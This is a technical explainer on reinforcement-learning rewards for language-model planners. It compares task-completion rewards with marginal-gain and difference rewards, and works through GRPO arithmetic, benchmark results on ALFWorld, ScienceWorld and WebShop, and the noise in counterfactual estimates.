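# Rewarding AI planners for how much their plans help, and the limits of scoring with one model

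## Planners, executors and scoring a plan by task completion

A language-model agent uses a large language model to work through a task by sending commands to an environment, such as a website or a simulated house, and reading the replies. Some agents divide the work between two models, a planner and an executor. The planner reads the task and writes a plan, usually a short list of steps. The executor receives the task and the plan and sends the commands. Developers can train the planner by reinforcement learning, in which they try out its plans, give each one a numerical score called the reward, and adjust the planner to make high-scoring plans more likely.

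What the planner learns depends on the reward. The obvious choice is to reward it when the executor finishes the task. Another is to reward the marginal gain, which is how much better the executor does with the plan than without it. There is dispute over whether using marginal gain instead of task completion changes what the planner learns, and whether one executor is enough to measure that gain.

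### One household task, two plans

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns simulated household chores into text games. An agent reads a description of a room and types commands such as "go to", "open", "take" and "heat". One task is to find two pillows and put them on the sofa. The opening description lists the furniture, including four cabinets, five drawers and twelve shelves, but not where the pillows are.

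*MPO* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes two attempts at this task by the same executor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The first plan sent the executor to the sofa and then to the side table to pick up a pillow, although nothing in the description placed a pillow there. The executor typed "go to sofa" and "go to sidetable" and got the reply "Nothing happens" each time. It searched some cabinets, tried the same commands again and never finished. The second plan began with "go to where the first pillow may be located". Following it, the executor listed the likely places, started with the armchair, found both pillows on it and carried them to the sofa one at a time.

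Xiong and colleagues blame the first failure on the instruction to go to the side table. The transcripts suggest that the wording of the executor's commands also contributed. The simulator numbers its furniture, and in the successful run the executor typed "go to sofa 1". With the first plan, it seems to have copied the plan's wording into commands that the simulator does not accept. If so, the plan's worth depended partly on how this executor interpreted it.

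Three benchmarks recur in research on planners. ALFWorld tests whether an agent can search rooms and handle objects in the right order, across six types of chore. A run (one complete attempt by the executor) scores 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. *ScienceWorld* (2022), by Wang, Jansen and colleagues, tests agents on 30 elementary-school science tasks, such as finding out whether a fork conducts electricity, and scores a run from 0 to 1 by the subgoals it meets. *WebShop* (2022), by Yao, Chen and colleagues, tests whether an agent can buy what a written request describes from a simulated store of 1.18 million products. It scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by how many of the requested attributes and options it has and whether it meets the price limit, and lowers the score if the product is the wrong type. On all three benchmarks, the score is the run's completion rate. *MemPlan* (2026)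 describes frontier agents as approaching the maximum score on ALFWorld.

### Training the planner while the executor stays fixed

In each round of training, the planner writes several different plans for one task, the executor attempts the task with each plan, and the environment scores the attempts. The training algorithm then changes the planner's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the better plans more likely and the worse ones less likely.

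The executor's weights usually stay fixed throughout, in which case researchers call the executor frozen. Any change in score then comes from the plans or from chance, not from improvements in the executor. Developers can also attach the finished planner to other executors, including commercial models whose weights they can't access. Researchers still use this arrangement. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a frozen executor to train a planner that writes reasoning traces, and *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) alternates, first training the executor to follow plans and then freezing it while the planner learns.

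Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, argue against separating the planner from the executor, because an executor may fail to follow plans from a planner developed apart from it. They trained one model to do both jobs. Across three base models and six benchmarks, this approach averaged 69.6 points, compared with 65.7 for planners and executors they trained separately. The drawback is that the model learns to plan for a single executor.

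A common algorithm for training planners is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of the group instead. For a group of G plans with rewards r₁ to r_G, the group-relative advantage of plan i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

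where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the planner writes four plans for the pillow task, and the executor succeeds with the first two and fails with the others. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is √((0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4) = 0.5. The two successful plans each get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the two failed plans each get (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. This uses the standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out, dividing by the size of the group. Dividing by one less than the group size would give +0.87 and −0.87.

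The update then raises the probability of the first two plans and lowers that of the others. In the basic version, every word of a plan has the same advantage, so a pointless step in a successful plan gets as much credit as the step that found the pillows. Two other terms limit how much one update can change the planner and how far the planner can drift from a reference version of itself.

If all four runs had succeeded, or all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the planner would learn nothing from the task. A single success in four gives +1.73 to the successful plan and −0.58 to each of the others, so a rare success weighs more than a common one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Some researchers therefore propose dropping the division,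 although this gives less weight to hard tasks that the model has only just begun to solve.

### Completion as the reward

The completion reward is the executor's completion rate with the plan, with nothing subtracted. Xiong and colleagues built Meta Plan Optimization (MPO) on it in March 2025. A "meta plan" is their term for a plan general enough to leave out the details of a particular room. They first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise successful demonstrations as plans, corrected the faulty ones by hand, and trained a planner based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the result. That planner then wrote five plans for each training task, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, now in the role of executor, attempted the task five times with each plan. The quality of a plan p was the mean completion rate of its five runs:

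Q(p) = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅) / 5

That makes 25 runs per task, or about 120,000 runs if the procedure covered all 4,804 training tasks in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

Xiong and colleagues kept the highest-quality and lowest-quality plans from each set of five, and skipped the task if all five tied. They trained on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for learning from pairs of preferred and rejected texts that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, comparing both probabilities with those from a saved copy of the model, and needs no separate reward model. It ignores the size of the difference in quality, so it treats a pair of plans that scored 1.0 and 0.0 the same way as a pair that scored 0.6 and 0.4.

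Five runs give only a rough estimate of a plan's quality on a benchmark where each run scores 0 or 1. If five equally good plans each led the executor to success half the time, their measured scores would all tie in only about 0.6% of cases, so MPO would nearly always build a preference pair from chance differences. Such pairs favour no particular kind of plan and should largely cancel over thousands of tasks, but they dilute the training signal from real differences between plans.

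Even so, the plans helped. Averaged over both benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 35.3 to 53.6 points out of 100. GPT-4o, which had supplied the first plans for imitation but had no part in scoring the planner's output, rose from 69.6 to 79.4. Xiong and colleagues also tested the planner as it stood after imitation and before preference training, using tasks with unfamiliar settings:

| Executor | Benchmark | No plan | Plans before preference training | Plans after preference training |
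|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ScienceWorld | 42.2 | 45.6 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ALFWorld | 28.4 | 43.3 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | ScienceWorld | 56.0 | 59.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | ALFWorld | 83.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ScienceWorld | 38.8 | 37.4 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ALFWorld | 75.4 | 73.9 | 82.8 |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did slightly worse with the early plans than with none. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a poor plan can mislead an executor. The pillow transcripts are stronger evidence for this than the scores, since the drop on ALFWorld was two tasks out of 134. The table does show that preference training improved the plans for all three executors, even though only one of them had been used for scoring. The size of the improvement varied considerably. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o gained 9.7 points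 in total, but 7.4 of those came from the imitation stage, before preference training.

The benefit also depended on the executor's size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, medium-sized models gained most. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, gained less, perhaps because it already planned well. The smallest, with 3 billion, did worse with plans than without, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to its weak ability to follow instructions. The plan's position in the prompt also mattered. On ScienceWorld, moving the plan from the task instruction into the executor's own reasoning cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 55.5 to 38.0, below the 42.2 it reached with no plan. A completion score therefore reflects the executor and the way the plan is delivered as well as the plan itself. MPO is still used for comparison. *As Expected?* (2026) runs it on ALFWorld with two newer small models, Qwen3.5-4B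 and Qwen3.5-9B, which score 88.1 and 90.3.

### Grading the text of the plan

A reward can also be based on the plan's text. *PEARL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner for questions that require a chain of software tools, and compares each plan with a reference plan. If the reference has m steps, every step that names the right tool in the right position earns 1/m. Lu and colleagues use another model, DeepSeek-V3, to grade each plan from 1 to 5 on correctness, format and how easily an executor can follow it, and they add these grades to rewards for well-formed output and for the outcome of the task. Text-based grades give the planner feedback even on tasks that the executor cannot yet finish. But under PEARL's rule, one harmless extra step at the start of a sound plan puts every later tool in the wrong position, so the plan may earn nothing. A judge model can give high grades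 to plans that merely read well, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on such models may pass on biases. Rewarding task completion avoids both problems, because any plan that gets the executor to the goal earns the reward, however it is written.

Plans that look good are often not the ones that help most. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer multi-step maths and trivia questions with the help of plans from language models, two for each question, and recorded 4,388 attempts. People's stated preferences, and the scores of models trained to predict such preferences, identified the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The success of a GPT-4o agent that carried out the same plans also predicted which plan helped people more less than 63% of the time. These results are a reason to measure how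 much a plan helps, and equally a reason to doubt that a plan that helps one executor will help another.

PEARL provides the main evidence against rewarding planners for task completion alone. When Wang, Lu and colleagues replaced their reference-matching reward with one based only on final task success, the success rate on ToolHop, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, fell from 56.5% to 23.4%. A likely explanation is that successes were scarce. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved only 9.8% of ToolHop tasks, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of plans that all fail. MPO was less exposed to this problem because its planner had already learned from demonstrations and, on ScienceWorld, unfinished tasks earned partial credit.

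The completion reward has a different problem when the executor often succeeds on its own, because a successful run doesn't show whether the plan was needed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finishes about three quarters of the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks with no plan, so a plan that made no difference would still earn an average reward of about 0.75. Xiong and colleagues compared executors with and without plans when they reported their results, but they didn't include that comparison in the reward that trained the planner. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object to the completion reward for this reason in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, which introduced the EAGLET planner. In their tests, GPT-5 averaged 84.5 points with no plan and 85.1 with MPO's plans, so the completion reward would have counted its successes in the plans' favor even though the plans barely raised its average.

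## What marginal gain means and what to compare against

Si and colleagues' objection to the completion reward points to a remedy, which is to subtract whatever the executor would have scored anyway. Let q be the probability that an executor completes a task with a given plan, and q₀ the probability that the same executor completes the same task without it. The plan's marginal gain is

u = q − q₀

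On benchmarks that give partial credit, q and q₀ are expected completion rates. The gain ranges from −1, when a plan turns certain success into certain failure, to +1, when it does the reverse. A plan that makes no difference has a gain of 0, no matter how often the executor succeeds.

Statisticians would call u a treatment effect, which is the difference between a subject's outcome with a treatment and the same subject's outcome without it. Medical trials compare groups because one patient cannot both take a drug and go without it. With a frozen executor, developers can observe both outcomes by resetting the environment and running the same task with and without the plan, and neither run affects the other. But executors usually generate text partly at random, so two runs from the same prompt can end differently, and a single pair of runs gives only a rough estimate of u. The estimate also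 applies only to that executor and that task.

### Rescued and spoiled tasks

Suppose for now that the executor is deterministic, so each task has one fixed outcome with its plan and one without. There are then four kinds of task: those the executor solves either way, those it fails either way, those it solves only with the plan (rescued tasks), and those it solves only without the plan (spoiled tasks).

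Take an executor that solves 80 of 100 tasks alone and 84 with plans. The net gain is 4 tasks, which equals the number rescued minus the number spoiled, since tasks with the same outcome either way cancel out. The two totals don't fix either number. Plans can rescue only tasks that the executor fails alone, and there are 20 of those, so the number rescued is at most 20. It is at least 4, because the number spoiled can't be negative. Both extremes fit the totals:

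| Kind of task | Fewest rescued | Most rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Solved either way | 80 | 64 |
| Rescued by the plan | 4 | 20 |
| Spoiled by the plan | 0 | 16 |
| Failed either way | 16 | 0 |

In the first case the plans do no harm, and the developer can use them everywhere. In the second they cause failures on 16 tasks that would otherwise succeed, so a developer who knew in advance which tasks needed a plan could reach 100 successes instead of 84. Only comparing results task by task can show which case holds. Xiong and colleagues found a similarly ambiguous result on ALFWorld, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed two fewer tasks when given early plans. Those plans could have helped on anywhere from 0 to 33 tasks and hurt on two more than they helped.

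Even task-by-task results can mislead when the executor samples its words. Suppose it has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and the plans make no difference. If developers run each task once with a plan and once without, the plans will appear to rescue about 16 tasks and spoil about 16 others. Developers need to repeat the runs for each task to separate these chance differences from real effects.

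### Three ways to turn the comparison into a training signal

The signed difference is the score with the plan minus the score without it. The thresholded gain is 1 if the run with the plan scores strictly higher and 0 otherwise. A harm filter produces no score. It discards plans with which the executor does worse and keeps the rest, for instance as examples for the planner to imitate. With a deterministic executor and tasks that score 0 or 1, the results are:

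| Kind of task | Signed difference | Thresholded gain | Harm filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved either way | 0 | 0 | keep |
| Rescued by the plan | +1 | 1 | keep |
| Spoiled by the plan | −1 | 0 | drop |
| Failed either way | 0 | 0 | keep |

Only the signed difference distinguishes help, harm and no effect. Under the thresholded gain, a plan that ruins a task gets the same 0 as a plan that changes nothing, so this reward does not discourage harmful plans on tasks that the executor always solves alone. The filter removes harmful plans but keeps useful and useless ones alike, so a planner that imitates the remaining plans may learn to write plans that do nothing.

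Chance also affects the three differently. Consider a useless plan for a task that the executor solves half the time. In a single pair of runs, the signed difference is +1 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time, so it averages 0. The thresholded gain averages 0.25 because it has no negative values to cancel the chance wins. Averaging over more runs before applying the threshold makes this worse, because exact ties become rarer. The useless plan comes out strictly ahead 34% of the time with three runs on each side, and 38% with five. A developer using a threshold would do better to require a minimum margin. The harm filter would discard this harmless plan a quarter of the time after a single pair of runs.

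*Correct Is Not Enough* uses the signed difference. Its training method, TraceLift, runs the frozen executor several times with a reasoning trace and the same number of times with that field left out of the prompt, then subtracts the success rate without the trace from the success rate with it. It multiplies the difference by a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning, and averages the product with the completion reward. Because of the multiplication, a well-written trace that lowers the executor's success rate incurs a larger penalty than a badly written one that lowers it by the same amount.

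The paper also varied the number of runs on each side. Planners built on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.8% on four coding benchmarks after training with one run, 54.9% with three and 53.2% with five. The paper suggests that five runs smooth out differences that the planner could have learned from. But the best and worst results differ by only about 21 of some 1,200 benchmark items, so ordinary variation between training runs could explain the gap just as well.

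### Difference rewards

The idea of rewarding a marginal contribution is older than language models. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, developed it for teams of learning agents that share a single score. A shared score tells each agent how the team did but not what the agent contributed. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) defined a "wonderful life utility", in which the designer fixes one agent's part at some arbitrary value, such as zero, and subtracts the resulting team score from the actual one. The name alludes to the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees his town as it would have been had he never been born. Later researchers mostly say "difference reward". For agent i it is

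Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where G is the team's reward, aᵢ is the agent's action, a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the other agents, and cᵢ is a default action. Marginal gain has the same form. The planner is the agent, its plan is the action, an empty guidance field is the default, and the executor is the rest of the team.

Suppose a team scores 10 and would have scored 7 if one agent had taken its default action. The agent's difference reward is 3. If the agent finds an action that raises the team's score to 12, its reward also rises by 2, to 5, because the subtracted 7 stays the same. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) explain in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that anything the agent does to raise its difference reward also raises the team's reward, because the subtracted term does not depend on the agent's actions. This guarantee fails if the agent can change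 the subtracted score. An agent that cut it from 7 to 3 while lowering the team's score from 10 to 9 would double its own reward. A frozen executor's score without guidance meets the condition, because the planner's text never reaches the executor in that run.

The team's own score satisfies the condition too, because nothing is subtracted from it. But a difference reward contains less noise from other agents' actions. With 100 agents acting at once, the shared score mostly depends on what the other 99 did.

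### Doing without a default action

Any fixed default keeps the agent's reward in line with the team's, but the choice of default affects how noisy the reward is and what it measures. Foerster and colleagues point out that a suitable default can be hard to find. In a battle game, for example, "do nothing" may mean standing still under fire, so almost any other action looks good by comparison.

*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) presented an alternative called aristocrat utility, which replaces the default with an average over all the actions the agent could have taken while the other agents' actions stay the same. Suppose the team would score 10 if an agent takes one action and 4 if it takes another, and the agent picks the first 75% of the time. The average is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5, so the first action earns 10 − 8.5 = +1.5 and the second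 earns 4 − 8.5 = −4.5.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested these rewards on a problem with 100 faulty measuring devices. Each device had an agent that decided whether to include it, and the aim was to bring the average error of the included devices close to zero. Over 1,000 runs, agents that received the team's score had difficulty learning. Agents that received aristocrat utility did best, and also beat a simple search that kept any better combination it found. Their lead over the search grew with the number of devices, up to a factor of twenty with 1,000 devices.

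If aristocrat utility weights its average by the agent's current action probabilities, the reward changes whenever the agent learns, which in turn changes what the agent learns. Foerster and colleagues avoided this circularity with counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA). COMA subtracts the same kind of average but trains agents by policy gradients, a family of methods in which such a baseline has no effect on the update on average. It also trains a separate network, called the critic, to predict the team's future reward for each action an agent could take, so it doesn't need to rerun the simulation for every alternative. In combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft, where each unit was an agent with a limited view, COMA outperformed other multi-agent policy gradient methods.

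Later work has questioned both the critic and the average. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) argues that the critic is hard to train, partly because the values it should predict keep shifting as it learns. The paper's method computes the difference directly from the reward function when developers know that function, and otherwise trains a network to predict only the immediate reward.

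COMA's average also needs a finite list of actions. No such list exists for simulated cars that choose a steering angle, so Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, drew the default at random from the agent's own past actions. A single draw worked better than an average of several. Nobody can list every possible plan either, and the closest equivalent to Huang's default would be an earlier plan by the same planner.

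Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, tested whether a learned critic can stand in for an actual rerun. Eight agents, which were small neural networks and not language models, controlled hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft fighting a simulated fire. For the difference reward, the simulator replayed each step without one agent's firefighting and measured how much more burned. Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each type of reward and scored them by how long each part of the map burned, so lower scores are better:

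| Reward | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Reward for fighting fire on or next to burning cells | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each alternative in all eight matched pairs of training runs. The critic did poorly partly because of a technical fault that stopped half the teams trained with it from learning, but removing the setting responsible did not help. The four critics Moghaddasi examined predicted the team's total reward well, with R² above 0.9, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than replay showed. Credit is a difference between two predictions, which can be much smaller than the error in either one. A developer who trained a model to predict q and q₀, instead of running the executor, would face the same risk.

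Replay worked well here partly because both versions of a step used the same random numbers for the fire's spread. When Moghaddasi drew them separately, the variance of the credit was 934 times larger, and 47% of the credit values were negative even though firefighting could never increase burning in this simulator. Developers can match the random events in an executor's environment in the same way, but they can't match the executor's own sampling as closely, because a plan changes the prompt and the same random seed soon produces different text.

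### Choosing the comparison for a plan

The natural default is to compare a plan against an empty guidance field. This measures the total effect of adding a plan, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to use a planner at all. But that total includes more than the effect of the advice, because a plan also makes the prompt longer, changes its layout and may lead the executor to reason more before acting. Xiong and colleagues found that moving their plans to another place in the prompt turned a gain into a loss, so presentation can matter a great deal.

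An irrelevant plan of equal length works like a placebo: it holds length and layout constant, so any remaining difference should come from the content. But the executor may follow the irrelevant plan. Instructions for heating an egg could send it to the microwave when it should be looking for pillows. Its score would then fall below what it achieves with no plan, making the real plan look better than it is. Neutral text, such as a general description of the house, is a safer placebo, although a developer would still need to check it against an empty field. *Correct Is Not Enough* offers indirect evidence that length alone does not explain the gains. With Qwen2.5-7B, the planner trained on TraceLift's reward wrote traces averaging 136 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 166 for a planner trained on completion alone. The executor scored 54.9% on the coding benchmarks with the shorter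 traces and 52.3% with the longer ones.

A cheap default is a plan that costs little to produce, such as one generic plan for every task or the output of the planner before its final stage of training. This comparison isolates what the extra effort adds. Xiong and colleagues' results for ALFWorld allow it to be set beside the comparison with no plan:

| Executor | Gain over no plan | Gain over plans from before preference training |
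|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.4 | 8.9 |

A planner can look good because it is compared against a weak default. The plans that took less compute to produce slightly hurt Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's performance, so the final plans show a larger gain over them than over an empty plan field.

The average-plan baseline is the mean result of the other plans the planner writes for the same task, and it comes closest to aristocrat utility. Comparing against it shows which plan is best but not whether any of them helps. Suppose an executor succeeds 80% of the time without a plan and 50%, 60% and 70% of the time with three plans. The third plan's success rate is 10 points above the average of the three but 10 points below the rate with no plan.

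Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, draw a similar distinction for teams of language models. Removal deletes an agent and runs the rest of the system without it, while retention keeps the agent and averages over what it might have written. Removal makes sense only if the rest of the system still works, which is usually true of an executor without a plan. Retention also suits systems that would break down without the agent. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that subtracting either the team's score without the agent or the average over the agent's possible outputs leaves the expected direction of learning unchanged. They also prove that once agents interact, no single number per agent can account for the value of every possible group, so an agent's contribution depends on which other agents are present. A plan's gain with one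 executor therefore may not carry over to another.

The empty field is also a flawed baseline if the executor always received plans during training. A prompt without a plan is then unfamiliar, and the executor may do badly for that reason alone. For example, suppose an executor solves 70% of tasks before this training, and afterwards solves 80% with plans but only 55% without them. The measured gain is 25 points, but the system is only 10 points better than the original executor working alone. The other 15 points appear because training made the executor worse without plans. *Memory Intelligence Agent* trains its executor to follow plans before freezing it, so this could happen in its design. Developers can guard against the problem by leaving the plan out of some of the executor's training examples, or by measuring the baseline with an executor that had the same amount of training without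 plans.

### Removing one language model from a team

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied removal to a pair of language models that solve mathematics problems together. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. During training, the Solver also answers each problem without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's raw reward is the joint answer's score minus the score of the Solver's solo answer. The Solver does not see the Thinker's text when it answers alone, so the subtracted score meets the condition for difference rewards. Unlike a frozen executor, the Solver also learns. Its reward combines the joint score with its solo score, which should discourage it from depending entirely on the Thinker.

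Li and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems and compared this method with giving both models the same reward for the final answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, they also tested what happened when they removed the Thinker after training:

| Model used for both roles | Shared reward | Counterfactual reward | Counterfactual reward, Thinker removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
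| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | not reported |

The counterfactual reward did better with all four models, but by only 5 to 11 problems out of 500, and each figure comes from a single training run. Across all the benchmarks, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons. It also used more computation, because the Solver had to produce extra answers.

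The last column gives the trained Thinker's marginal gain, which was 4.6 points for the smallest model and about 1.5 for the two larger ones. With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the Solver trained under the counterfactual reward did slightly better alone than the Thinker and Solver trained under the shared reward did together. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better Solver and the different reward it received, rather than from more useful reasoning by the Thinker.

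Ben-Gal and Tong studied a different arrangement, in which several agents each answer a question and a router picks one answer to be scored. Suppose the router picks the first of two agents 80% of the time. If both agents are right, removing the first changes nothing, so its contribution is 0. If only the first is right, its contribution is 0.8, and if only the second is right, it is −0.8. Ben-Gal and Tong used the answers and scores already produced in training to estimate the effect of removing each agent, instead of rerunning the system without it.

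They trained small Llama models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With three agents, accuracy rose by 3.4 points using the estimated contribution as the reward and by 4.6 points using the shared reward, a difference well within chance. In the nine-agent test, they placed copies of the same model in each team and gave each copy a different reward. The copy rewarded for its contribution beat the copy given the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one of the higher learning rates, accuracy collapsed in 4 of 10 copies with the shared reward and in none with the contribution reward.

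The size of the team probably explains the difference. In one of the agent roles, updates from the contribution reward were 41% as noisy as those from the shared reward with three agents, and 9% as noisy with nine. The estimation method also matters. When a trained router strongly favored certain agents, the estimate had to divide by very small probabilities, and its noise rose to 15 times that of the shared reward. Running an executor without a plan avoids that division, but a planner has less to gain from the subtraction than an agent in a large team, because it has only one teammate and no subtraction can remove the luck in that executor's run with the plan.

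## When subtracting the baseline changes what the planner learns

GRPO scores each plan relative to other plans for the same task. With one frozen executor, all of those plans have the same no-guidance baseline. Subtracting it lowers every reward in the group by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the planner learns exactly what it would have learned from the completion reward.

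### Why a shared baseline cancels

Let rᵢ be the completion reward of plan i, and let b be the executor's baseline on the task. Subtracting b from every reward in the group gives

mean(r − b) = mean(r) − b

(rᵢ − b) − mean(r − b) = rᵢ − mean(r)

std(r − b) = std(r)

Subtracting the same baseline from every plan's reward doesn't change a plan's distance from the mean or the standard deviation, so the group-relative advantage stays the same. The appendix to *Correct Is Not Enough* proves this as a lemma for any subtracted amount that depends on the task but not on the plan. In the pillow example, four plans earned 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the executor succeeds 75% of the time on its own, the marginal gains are 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 and −0.75. Their mean is −0.25 and their standard deviation is still 0.5, so the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1.

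Subtracting the same number from every plan's score also leaves preference pairs unchanged. MPO compares five plans, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring plans stay the same, so DPO trains on the same pair.

This weakens the objection that poor plans get high rewards when the executor is capable. A useless plan may well get a raw reward of 0.75, but GRPO never uses the raw reward on its own. If the other plans for that task score about as much, none of them gets credit on average.

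Older policy-gradient methods don't compare plans in groups, but the baseline has no effect on their average update either. They multiply a plan's reward by ∇log π(p), the direction in which to move the planner's weights to make plan p more likely, where π(p) is the plan's current probability. Subtracting b from the reward therefore takes this amount from the average update:

b × Σ π(p) ∇log π(p) = b × Σ ∇π(p) = b × ∇1 = 0

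The sum runs over all possible plans, whose probabilities always add up to 1. Ben-Gal and Tong's proof for teams of models also covers a random baseline, as long as its expected value doesn't depend on the agent's output. They conclude that such a baseline can help only by making updates less noisy.

Subtracting the baseline can help a method that learns from one plan at a time. If the executor succeeds 75% of the time, training raises the probability of almost every plan it tries, and the planner needs many tries to learn which plans work better. Subtracting 0.75 from the reward removes most of that shared increase. GRPO already removes it by subtracting the group's mean reward. PPO removes it with its second model, which would learn to predict a number lower by b if the baseline b were subtracted.

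A signal that reduces noise under one training method may not reduce it under another. In Ben-Gal and Tong's tests with three agents, the mean squared size of an update with one contribution signal was 0.73 times that with the shared reward. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the ratio was 1.92.

### What thresholding does instead

The thresholded gain compares two scores without subtracting them, so the proof above doesn't cover it. Consider a task that scores 0 or 1, with one run that uses the plan and one independent run that doesn't. The reward is 1 only if the run with the plan succeeds and the other fails, which gives an expected reward of

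q × (1 − q₀)

The factor 1 − q₀ is the same for every plan, so plans for one task keep the order they have under the completion reward. The size of the reward does change from task to task. The figures below are calculations from the formulas, for a perfect plan that always leads to success and a useless plan that changes nothing:

| Reward | Plan | Executor succeeds alone 25% of the time | Executor succeeds alone 90% of the time |
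|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Completion | Useless | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Marginal gain | Perfect | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Marginal gain | Useless | 0 | 0 |
| Thresholded gain | Perfect | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Thresholded gain | Useless | 0.19 | 0.09 |

On the easy task, thresholding shrinks the gap between the perfect and the useless plan from 0.10 to 0.01, which shifts the planner's training toward tasks that the executor usually fails. This shift may be good, and it fits Si and colleagues' stated aim of a planner that handles tasks of varying difficulty.

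The effect of the shift depends on whether all plans in a group are compared with the same run without a plan. If they are and that run succeeds, every plan gets 0 and the group gives GRPO no learning signal. If the run fails, each plan gets its completion reward. With a shared run, thresholding therefore amounts to training on the completion reward and skipping each task with probability q₀, the chance that the run without a plan succeeds.

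If the executor instead makes a fresh run without guidance for every plan, chance decides which plans get rewarded. Take four perfect plans for a task with q₀ = 0.9. The completion reward gives all four a score of 1, and GRPO correctly makes no change. Under the thresholded gain, each plan has only a 10% chance of a reward, because its unguided run must fail. In about 34% of groups, only some of the plans get a reward, and GRPO favors those plans even though all four are equally good. Si and colleagues describe running the executor with and without guidance for each task and plan, which suggests separate runs. Separate runs make no difference if the executor is deterministic, because a rerun then gives the same result.

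Thresholding can also change which plan ranks higher on benchmarks with partial credit, such as ScienceWorld and WebShop. Suppose an executor always scores 0.5 alone. With plan A it always scores 0.6, and with plan B it scores 1.0 half the time and 0.4 the other half. Plan B has the higher average score, 0.7 against 0.6, but plan A has the higher thresholded gain, 1 against 0.5, because it beats the baseline every time. Thresholding therefore favors small, dependable improvements over large, uncertain ones. A developer might want that preference, but it comes from the threshold rather than from measuring marginal gain.

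Si and colleagues also multiply the thresholded gain by (1 + α)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, where n is the number of steps the executor took without the plan, m is the number it took with the plan, and α is a constant they set to 0.2. This favors plans that lead to shorter runs. If all the plans share one run without guidance, (1 + α)ⁿ multiplies every reward by the same amount. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then removes that factor, as long as the rest of the reward is equal across plans. The planner still learns to prefer short runs, but it could learn that from m alone.

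### How noisy the measured gain is

If the executor makes K independent runs with the plan and K without it, the variance of the estimated gain on a 0-or-1 task is

(q(1 − q) + q₀(1 − q₀)) / K

The variance of the estimated gain is largest when both success rates are one half, where it equals 1/(2K) for K runs with the plan and K without. With K = 3, the standard deviation can therefore reach √(1/6), or about 0.41. A plan that raises an executor's success rate from 75% to 80% has a gain of 0.05, but three runs with the plan and three without estimate that gain with a standard deviation of 0.34. Guaranteeing a standard deviation of at most 0.05 would take 200 runs with the plan and 200 without.

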